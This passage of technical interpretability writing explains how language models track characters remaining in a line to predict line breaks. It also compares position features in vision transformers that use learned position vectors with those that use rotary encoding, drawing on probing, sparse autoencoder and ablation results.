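A single boundary head's output doesn't determine how many characters are left. In one case, it is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different shifts, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two cases. Later layers combine the number of characters left with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary gave an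 AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the model's count of characters in the line. In one prompt with a line width of 50, the current line had 42 characters, leaving room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. Replacing the six-dimensional representation of the count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the representation increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe, because they show that the model uses this representation to predict line breaks.

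They could also distort the count by changing the prompt. The characters "@@" mark the start of a section in files that record changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to them as if they were a line break. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly other symbols used in code. Since "@@" changes the count without changing the token's true place in the line, the count must come from what the heads attend to.

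Much smaller models also learn to break lines. In an earlier study, Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions by the skill they seem to require and found line breaks among the 400 largest groups for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that model size alone does not determine how well open models break lines. Neither result shows whether Pythia has neurons for absolute position.

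### Absolute and rotary encoding in vision transformers

The most direct comparison of features under the two encodings comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that add a learned position vector to each patch with four that use rotary encoding. Each image had 14 rows and 14 columns of patches. In the rotary models, half of the pairs in each head rotate according to the patch's row and half according to its column.

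Sparse autoencoders were trained on the residual stream entering the third block of the models with learned position vectors. About 20 of 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns, and together they covered the grid. In one model, zeroing these features lowered a probe's accuracy in identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing the same number of random features lowered it only to 99.1%.

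The classifier used these features. Mannes and colleagues swapped the features' activations between patches of the same image, which gave the patches the wrong positions without changing the pixels. Accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points more than when they swapped the activations between corresponding patches of different images. The second swap is a good control because it also keeps the features at their usual strength but doesn't change the position they indicate.

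The autoencoders revealed no comparable features in the rotary models. The most selective features were, on average, two to three times less specific to a row or column. However, the autoencoders distorted the spatial structure of those models, so failing to find features with them is weak evidence that none exist. Removing the rotations gave stronger evidence. Without the row rotations, a probe could no longer recover a patch's row but could still recover its column, and the reverse was true without the column rotations.

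Rotary models could also restore position after losing it. Mannes and colleagues switched off every rotation in the first six of twelve blocks. By the last block, 50% to 71% of the usual spatial structure had returned, measured by how closely the similarity of patch vectors followed distance on the grid. Particular heads restored much of this structure, and most of them restored mainly rows or mainly columns. When Mannes and colleagues zeroed the positional features in the models with learned vectors, the structure did not return.

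This difference partly results from the test's design, because the later blocks of a rotary model get new position information from their own rotations, while the learned vectors are added only once. Still, it matters in practice that removing position once from the residual stream can have a lasting effect in a model like GPT-2, whereas a rotary model can compute it again.

In a model trained with both learned position vectors and rotary encoding, the learned vectors supplied most of the spatial structure in the early blocks, and the rotations supplied most of it in the late blocks. Removing the rotations cut classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though a probe then recovered exact position slightly better than before (88.6% instead of 85.1%).

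Only one pair of models, one with learned position vectors and one with rotary encoding, shared a training recipe. As in the larger comparison, spatial structure was present from the input in the model with learned vectors and developed over the early blocks in the rotary model. The encoding therefore probably causes this difference in timing, but differences in training could explain some of the other contrasts.

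The comparison applies only partly to text, because these image models have no causal mask. With every rotation turned off, the accuracy of predicting position from the rotary models fell to chance. A language model would still have the mask, and position neurons form even in models with no other source of positional information, so the absence of positional features in rotary vision transformers doesn't imply that rotary language models lack position neurons.

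Rotary encoding needs a fixed reference point to yield absolute position in either kind of model. In the image models, this point seems to be the edge of the image. Probes for row and column were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the edge but only 14% to 56% in the interior. A patch in the top row has nothing above it, so a head that attends one row up behaves differently there. In text, the mask hides the end from each token, so only the beginning can be the reference point. Absolute position should then be clearest near the start, and Ruscio and colleagues found most of it there in Llama, Qwen and Mistral.
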